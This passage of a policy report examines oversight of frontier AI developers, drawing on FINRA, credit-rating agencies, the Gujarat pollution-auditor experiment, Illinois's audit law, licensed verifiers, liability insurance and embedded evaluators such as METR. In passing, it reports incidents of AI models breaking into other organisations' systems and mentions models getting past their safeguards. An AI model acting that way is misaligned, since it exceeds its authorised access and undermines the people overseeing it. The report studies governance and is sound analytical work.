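FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised its member firms. It oversees more than 3,000 firms under a 1938 law that let brokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC. Almost every firm that trades shares for the public must belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only general one, so a firm that wants to avoid its rules has to leave much of the business.

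FINRA writes its own rules, but it must submit changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves or rejects most of them. Some changes, such as fee changes, can take effect immediately, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend the rules without FINRA's consent and remove FINRA's officers for misconduct.

Brokers pay for all this through fees based on their revenue, trading and number of employees. They cannot use these fees as leverage, as members of a voluntary club could, because a firm that withholds them cannot keep trading. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on the board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, raises a remaining concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board's priorities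 shift with them.

FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, or expel it, and can suspend or bar brokers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly over outages that had locked them out during market turmoil. Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Courts have treated this public supervision as a condition of FINRA's power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power on its own. Supervision also gives self-regulators some protection from competition law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Texas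 dealer without giving him an explanation or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, because the SEC did supervise those.

An unsupervised AI standards body would be in a position closer to that of the exchange in 1963. Suppose the Standards Authority told Google to stop renting computing power to a developer that had refused its tests. The developer could sue, and the authority would have no federal approval to cite in its defence. The penalties that would make the body effective would therefore also carry the most legal risk.

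### How well FINRA has done

In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), the legal scholar Andrew Tuch reviewed FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. FINRA's rules covered investment bankers, but he found that it had seldom disciplined them over their work for corporate clients, such as advising on mergers. The small number of cases could mean that the bankers behaved well, but in 2011 a Delaware judge concluded, on preliminary evidence, that Barclays had manipulated the sale of the food company Del Monte while advising its board.

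Tuch's study is relevant to AI because investment banks resemble frontier developers more than ordinary stockbrokers do. Both are few in number and rich, and their most important decisions are hard for outsiders to see. FINRA hears about dishonest stockbrokers when customers complain, but a developer's customers would not be in a position to notice if it chose a convenient test.

FINRA has also struggled with persistent offenders among the brokers it has traditionally overseen. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA has had a rule that lets it make a firm with an exceptionally bad history set money aside or accept limits on its business only since 2022, more than 80 years after its predecessor began policing brokers.

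FINRA's biggest known failure involved Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC also missed the fraud for years, so public oversight did not make up for the private regulator's failure.

One argument for FINRA is that the alternative, direct supervision by the SEC, has been worse staffed. The SEC supervises investment advisers directly, and its staff told Congress in January 2011 that they had examined only 9% of advisers in the previous financial year. Examiners visited brokers, whom FINRA oversees, far more often. The options the staff gave Congress included a self-regulatory organisation for advisers. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which Egan and his colleagues needed for their study. This evidence shows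 that a private body can raise the money to look for wrongdoing, but it doesn't prove that one punishes wrongdoing better.

### The AI plan beside FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly every firm that trades for the public | Volunteers at first, later any developer selling a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
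| Who approves the rules | The SEC, for most changes | Not specified | Not announced |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent experts in the majority | Not announced |
| Funding | Compulsory fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Exclusion from the US market, once mandatory | Not set out |

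FINRA is a fairly good comparison for Hassabis's proposal once the review becomes mandatory. It is a much weaker comparison for the Standards Authority, even though *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based their plan on FINRA. The Authority would be funded by industry and have no supervisor or compulsory members, which makes it closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme.

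A developer could resign from the authority over a critical report, whereas a stockbroker that resigned from FINRA would lose its business. Suppose four developers each paid the authority $50 million a year, and it reported that one of them had left a model poorly protected. If that developer resigned, the authority would lose a quarter of its budget and all access to the developer's models. The other three would have to replace the money, or the staff would have to soften their reports to keep members from leaving.

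### Is a voluntary body better than waiting?

Defenders of the plan can say that it would at least create an authority. Borak (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic see fast-changing industry practices as a way to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". An industry body could write a common rule faster than a legislature. This argument is sound but limited, because the two companies were describing practices developed alongside government oversight, which the current plan lacks.

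Bill Gates and former Meta executive Nick Clegg both criticised self-regulation in September. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, worried about leaving the companies so much freedom when new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other. "This is no substitute for hard law," he said.

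The companies' past behaviour supports Robinson's argument. Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the best grade, a C+, and that xAI failed.

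A public supervisor can also expose a standards body to political interference. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June show why a developer might fear such a regulator. SEC supervision would not fully solve the problem, because a 2025 executive order requires even independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. A body with no public supervisor avoids this interference but has no power to compel anyone. Gadinis's alternative would have to get that power from another source, such as a statute or a court.

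### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

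Each company promised four layers of checks. First, it would monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, with controls against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team would check that these controls worked. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator would do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the process and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

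The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore write its own controls, choose and pay the auditor, and receive the report. The independent board committee is the main check on this, but its members owe their duties to the company, and the accord does not require the committee to publish anything.

No law enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. Existing law might still apply to a company that lied about keeping its promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, and California's SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk.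 Because both target dishonesty, a company that openly dropped a promise would probably not be penalised under either.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines are the most concrete part of the arrangement, because anyone can check in February whether each company has named an auditor. But each company sets its own minimum standards, and the deadlines don't specify how strict those standards must be.

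The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter from a US research organisation, concludes that the four promises go little further than what leading developers had already offered. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had recently said they would give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to the newsletter, the regular meetings could matter more. Amodei had said companies needed a waiver from competition law to discuss safety together, and the accord might work as one if the government treats it that way. But it would give limited protection, because the president cannot stop customers from suing, as ChatGPT and Claude subscribers already have.

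The companies have since also backed softer commitments. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which the industry helped write. One principle is that developers and users of AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

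### Keeping industry money away from the standards

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their article in July, when a federally supervised body still looked likely, but most of their advice applies to any version of such a body. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and co-author Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. In their view, adding public members to the board does not fix this. They want to divide the work among organisations with separate funding.

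One organisation would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it could take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. The article suggests pairing the RAND Corporation, which has experience of classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

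Under this design, a developer that disliked a threshold could not threaten the budget of the people who wrote it. It could still argue with them and would know more than they did, so information capture would remain possible. The companies' money would also shape the evaluation tools. If the shared software measured hacking well and manipulation badly, evaluators would tend to find more hacking than manipulation, whatever the specification required.

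In the second proposal, Nguyen and colleagues call for multi-year contracts that commit a developer to both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally. Developers now let outsiders test their models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Under such a contract, the offended developer in the earlier example could not withdraw its $50 million or its access until the term ended. It could still refuse to sign the next contract, so the proposal would delay the threat of withdrawal without removing it. Only a law that required developers to join, like the one that makes brokers join FINRA, would remove the threat.

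Some other recommendations deal with problems that FINRA never faced. A body that tests every leading model before release will learn how to use them for attacks, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues would publish a simple rating, give the detailed findings to the developer in confidence and classify only the dangerous technical details. They would set these tiers from the start, since officials tend to classify more and more without fixed limits. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because the EU and Japan are unlikely to accept an American industry's certificate as an international standard.

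The advice to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, instead of one model on one date, is harder to judge. Models change too quickly for a single test result to stay valid. But Responsible Care's auditors certified processes too, with no measurable benefit. An AI developer's certificate would mean more than Responsible Care's only if the monitoring included measured results, such as how often a model got past its safeguards.

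The hardest practical question is who would pay for the specifications. Taxpayers could, but then a president or Congress could cut the budget. Private donors could, but some of the largest supporters of AI safety work have invested in developers, including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round. A compulsory levy on developers, collected and distributed by a public agency, would provide steadier money. Nguyen and colleagues' rule against industry money seems to forbid a levy. But a levy would remove the customer's freedom to take its business elsewhere, which did the most damage at the rating agencies.

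## Can auditors paid by the developer judge it fairly?

Hiring an outside auditor does not by itself make the oversight of AI developers independent. The auditor may check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and under most current plans the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence that payment matters comes from credit ratings and from an experiment with factories in India. In the experiment, auditors reported more honestly and factories polluted less once the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

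The value of an audit also depends on the standard. Alder, the invented developer, treats a model as dangerous only if it can disable a national power grid. An honest auditor would confirm that Alder had run its power-grid test, recorded the result correctly and released a model below the threshold. The report would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was safe. Paying the auditor differently would not help, because nobody had asked whether the threshold was sensible.

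### When the seller pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and AAA is the highest grade. Until about 1970, the American agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Under this issuer-pays model, a company could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion it liked best.

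Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While investors still paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit. This is good evidence that payment influenced the ratings, but not that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before.

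Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), a type of security that did much of the damage in the financial crisis. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells investors claims on the pool in layers. The top layer is repaid first, so it can earn an AAA rating if the layers below are thick enough to absorb the likely losses.

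One leading credit rating agency had a model for deciding how large the AAA layer of a CDO could be, but it often approved a larger one. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the biggest increases over its limit, and those with bigger increases later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's looser standard for AA. After accounting for both departures, the average AAA layer had the protection appropriate to a BBB rating, which is near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy.

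Griffin and Tang could not compare these ratings with ratings of similar CDOs that investors had paid for, so their study does not prove that fees were the cause. Analysts may have been too optimistic about house prices. But an agency that started from the size its customer wanted and worked backwards would have produced the same pattern.

Reputations built over decades did not keep the rating agencies impartial, although defenders of paid auditors argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one fee. The agencies also depended less on each client than an auditor of AI developers would, because thousands of companies issue bonds and only a handful build frontier models. An auditor that offended one developer could lose a large part of its possible market.

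### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For years each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another arrangement at 473 factories over two years, assigning 233 at random to the new arrangement and leaving the rest under the old one.

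The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the chosen factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as though chosen to pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the factories that had not hired them, so the difference did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

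The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements had the largest effect. The repeated measurements would be the hardest of the three to apply to AI. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and get a number to compare with the auditor's, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about how well a model hacks. Still, a second team could repeat some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, and a large gap between the results would at least need an explanation.

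Honest reports led to cleaner air because a regulator could punish factories for exceeding a public limit. California's SB 53 sets no similar limit that officials could enforce if an honest auditor found that Alder's model could help amateurs attack hospitals.

### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois passed the first American state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law uses the same definition of a large frontier developer as California.

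Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Rating agencies had the same conflict, even though they too got their fees whether or not the bond later defaulted. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer while earning consulting fees from it.

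The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's safety framework provisions. These largely match California's law, including the duty to follow the published framework. The auditor must also describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Alder would probably pass. Birch, the invented developer that promised 30 days of outside testing and stopped after 20, would have to explain the shortfall to an auditor who could read its testing records.

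The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. This would be a real improvement on the present system, in which outsiders can compare a developer's conduct only with what it publishes. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal evidence about whether the model could work independently for long periods. It would also have had to decide for itself what OpenAI's ambiguous promise meant.

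Officials may see less than the auditor. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state, but may first remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If officials ask for the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

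TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but not for the safety of AI models. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply did not address what the audits would measure. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0.

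The White House accord will bring auditors in sooner. Its signatories agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the companies' minimum internal standards are due. A company can therefore hire its auditor before it decides what the auditor will check.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 | White House accord |
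|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer | Not specified, presumably the developer |
| What the auditor checks against | Public pollution limits | Public pollution limits | The law's disclosure duties and the developer's own framework | The developer's own controls |
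| Who checks the auditor | Rarely anyone | A second team, on a random sample | No one has that duty | No one has that duty |

Both AI schemes resemble the system that failed in Gujarat, except that Gujarat's auditors had a public limit to measure against. Illinois could copy part of the Gujarat experiment with little new administration. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement with a state agency and pay it a fee. The legislature could let the same agency collect the cost of the audits and assign auditors from an approved list.

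After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress let private firms keep auditing company accounts but set up a public board in 2002 to inspect their work. Illinois has no equivalent for AI audits.

### Licensed verifiers

Some reformers want the government to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify whether developers meet safety outcomes that the government sets. Fathom, the non-profit that has done most to promote IVOs, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this separates the company that builds the model from the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard. The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a Fathom advocate, compares an IVO's work to crash-testing a product rather than auditing whether a company kept its word. An IVO that tested the product in this way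 could fail Alder.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". In Hadfield and Clark's version (*Regulatory Markets*, 2026), the government decides on the outcome and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company covered by the law must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another. The regulators compete on price and convenience but not on strictness, because any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome loses its licence. Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who defended his company against the charge of regulatory capture.

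The proposal's main example is biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would decide which testers could give "high confidence" that a model does not help people who lack a state's resources make dangerous toxins. The group would at first judge what counts as high confidence, and might later replace its judgement with measurements. Developers would no longer set the threshold, but the government would need experts good enough to question the testers' conclusions.

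Hadfield and Clark acknowledge these weaknesses, citing the rating agencies and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as warnings of what happens when nobody properly oversees the private body. They also concede that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a kind of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier. One advantage they claim is that officials could watch five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. But with only a handful of frontier developers, there might be as many private regulators to supervise as developers.

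The plan also depends on measurable outcomes. A state can count the crashes among cars that each private regulator supervises and withdraw its licence if there are too many. Catastrophes are too rare for this to work, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence as easily as a strict one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies that have shown they are independent of industry. These bodies would publish standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return for taking part, a certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A body that ignored violations could lose its licence.

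Ball argues that the law seldom holds providers of basic technologies responsible for their customers' crimes. Victims of telephone fraud, for instance, cannot sue the phone company. He also thinks that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first real standards, one lawsuit at a time. This would certainly make the law less predictable, but neither the developers nor the firms they hire would control the process.

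The earlier example of light, medium and strict safeguards, in which the developer bears 10% of the harm, shows the danger of rewarding certification with a legal shield. Suppose a lenient IVO certifies light safeguards and the shield removes the whole 10%. The developer then pays only for the safeguards, $10 million for light or $40 million for medium, so it has no financial reason to do more than the certificate requires. The shield would do much less harm with a strict IVO, so it matters even more that the developer chooses the IVO.

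California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given a similar shield to developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the Attorney General. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law creating a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The Connecticut pilot should produce some evidence on whether IVOs ever refuse a certificate, but frontier developers may have little reason to take part when a certificate would help them in only one state's courts.

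### Would insurers make better judges?

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) says he thinks the IVO plans repeat the rating agencies' mistake. He expects developers to shop around until they find a lenient IVO, so competition will make IVOs laxer. Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lax IVO's licence. Weil replies that a government with the expertise and independence to police IVOs well would have much less need of them.

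Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a rival. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO, who would then work for a company that loses money when they are wrong. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

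Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) often cite it as a private certifier that works. But it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this is tolerable for a product like a toaster, which mostly endangers the people who buy it, but much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers.

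The same example shows how insurance could work. Suppose courts would make the developer pay for all $10 billion of harm, but it would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion. It therefore bears 10% of the harm and chooses light safeguards, at a total cost of $30 million. Now suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Safeguards | Cost | Premium | Expected loss of the developer's own money | Total |
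|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $10m | $100m | $20m | $130m |
| Medium | $40m | $25m | $5m | $70m |
| Strict | $100m | $5m | $1m | $106m |

The developer now prefers medium safeguards, which are also the best for society. But this depends on the insurer being able to tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% one. If it charged the same premium for every level of safeguard, the developer would go back to light ones. Insurance also does little if victims rarely win in court, because the insurer would expect to pay few claims. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), liability rules drive the demand for insurance in many industries.

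Insurers have weaknesses too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers have been adding AI exclusions to their policies and lack the data on past losses that they need to set prices. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply that data, and recommends licensing IVOs so that insurers could work with them.

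On pricing, Weil argues that insurers covered satellites and nuclear plants before they had any record of losses. They can charge more when a developer's models are hard to assess, which gives the developer a reason to be open. This is plausible for ordinary accidents, but premiums set this way may mostly reflect how nervous the insurer is, in which case better safeguards would lower them only slowly.

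Insurers with their own money at stake can still judge risk badly, as AIG did before 2008. It sold protection on tens of billions of dollars of CDOs and misjudged them as badly as the rating agencies had, partly because it did not have to set aside enough capital to pay claims. The US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good judgement, and wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

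Insurers could not fully cover the largest risks. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any group of insurers could pay. An insurer would have no more to lose from a catastrophe on that scale than a paid auditor would, so the premium would not reflect the risk. He suggests making insurers disclose their risk assessments, keeping some direct public oversight, and having developers share the cost of one another's disasters, as nuclear operators do.

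Trout (2024) would have the government act as the insurer instead, charging developers a fee for each large training run. If the fee depended only on computing power, as Trout recommends, it would discourage large runs but charge a careful developer as much as a careless one for the same run. The frontier laws focus on extreme risks, so mandatory insurance would improve the incentives for smaller accidents more than for the ones that worry legislators most. Weil replies that the same precautions, such as better containment during testing, reduce both kinds of accident.

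Developers might also face pressure to accept audits without a new law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits. He thinks large customers, investors and insurers could demand them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A hospital buying a model would want to know that it will not harm patients, but the hospital has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone attack another hospital.

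### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted by Townhall. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to the same arrangement. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, as an example.

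An embedded evaluator can see what an annual auditor would miss, such as a test the company quietly dropped or a worried engineer whom a manager overruled. Embedded evaluation is closer to INPO's visiting teams at nuclear plants than to Responsible Care's checks on paperwork. An embedded evaluator can also say that a company's threshold is too weak, because the job isn't limited to checking whether the company follows its own framework.

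IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that the developers are choosing the evaluators themselves. Their pledges also left open who would pay the evaluators, how much the evaluators would see and whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. No law stops a company from taking back the evaluators' badges.

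Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the case shows that a contract for embedded evaluators would need to settle in advance which information employees may share with them without asking permission.

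### Is METR independent?

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves, and it also investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

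When Amodei named METR, David Sacks replied that people should stop pretending it was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article, adds that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei and that METR has links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI safety. Amodei's sister Daniela, also a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company and co-founded the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

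The most specific allegation comes from newsletter writer Kevin Bass, who claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to finance Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim but says Protos has not checked it. Forbes put the stake that Moskovitz and his wife had donated at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in their foundation, with "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

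METR says it accepts no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. It relies mainly on donations and announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Infobae lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, alongside groups linked to effective altruism. The companies do give METR access to their models and extensive free use for testing. METR's donation rule is stricter than that of Brundage's institute, which accepts gifts from AI companies' current and former employees below executive level.

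METR's rules deal with the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because no developer can cut METR's fee after a bad report. A donor whose foundation owns Anthropic shares creates a weaker conflict of interest, because METR has other donors and this donor does not need the money personally. METR could reduce that conflict by publishing how much each donor gives.

Personal ties are harder to avoid because most people who can test a frontier model learned how at a company that builds them. Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers even with its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A rule against hiring developers' former employees would leave it with even fewer researchers. These ties matter most for what Kwak calls cultural capture, in which evaluators sincerely share the outlook of the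 people they evaluate.

Critics accuse METR both of going easy on Anthropic and of belonging to a movement that exaggerates the dangers of AI. Both accusations could be true only if METR treated Anthropic more gently than its rivals, which anyone could check against METR's published work. METR's eight-week inquiry into four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems is a better test than its known criticisms of OpenAI, because a group that favoured Anthropic might also criticise Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic agreed to the inquiry but could have refused, so METR still depends on the company for access even though it takes no money from Anthropic.

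The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may look into some of these relationships. In October it confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the FTC also plans to subpoena third-party organisations (as described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). That report does not name METR, and a demand for documents is not an accusation. If METR receives a subpoena, the FTC could examine contracts and payments that the public cannot see. For example, Good Ventures' latest tax filing groups its private investments into general categories and does not mention Anthropic by name.

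## How can governments keep control of the standards?

An embedded evaluator could tell Alder, the hypothetical developer with the power-grid threshold, that its safety framework is too weak, but only a government could make Alder change it. Governments can do this by rejecting a developer's standard or by setting a minimum that every developer must meet. Both powers depend on officials who can test models themselves. Rules on hiring, lobbying and secrecy make it harder for developers to win those officials over.

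### Approving or rejecting a developer's framework

Under California's SB 53, officials can punish a developer for breaking its framework but cannot reject a weak one. If Alder needed approval for its framework, it would have to justify its threshold before releasing a model, and officials could send the framework back.

The American electricity industry has worked this way for almost 20 years. Power companies used to follow voluntary rules from their own industry body. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability rules compulsory. The industry body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), still drafts them, but a public agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, has to approve them. In 2007 the Commission approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards and ordered NERC to improve 56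 of the 83. It can also order new ones. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, the Commission gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security.

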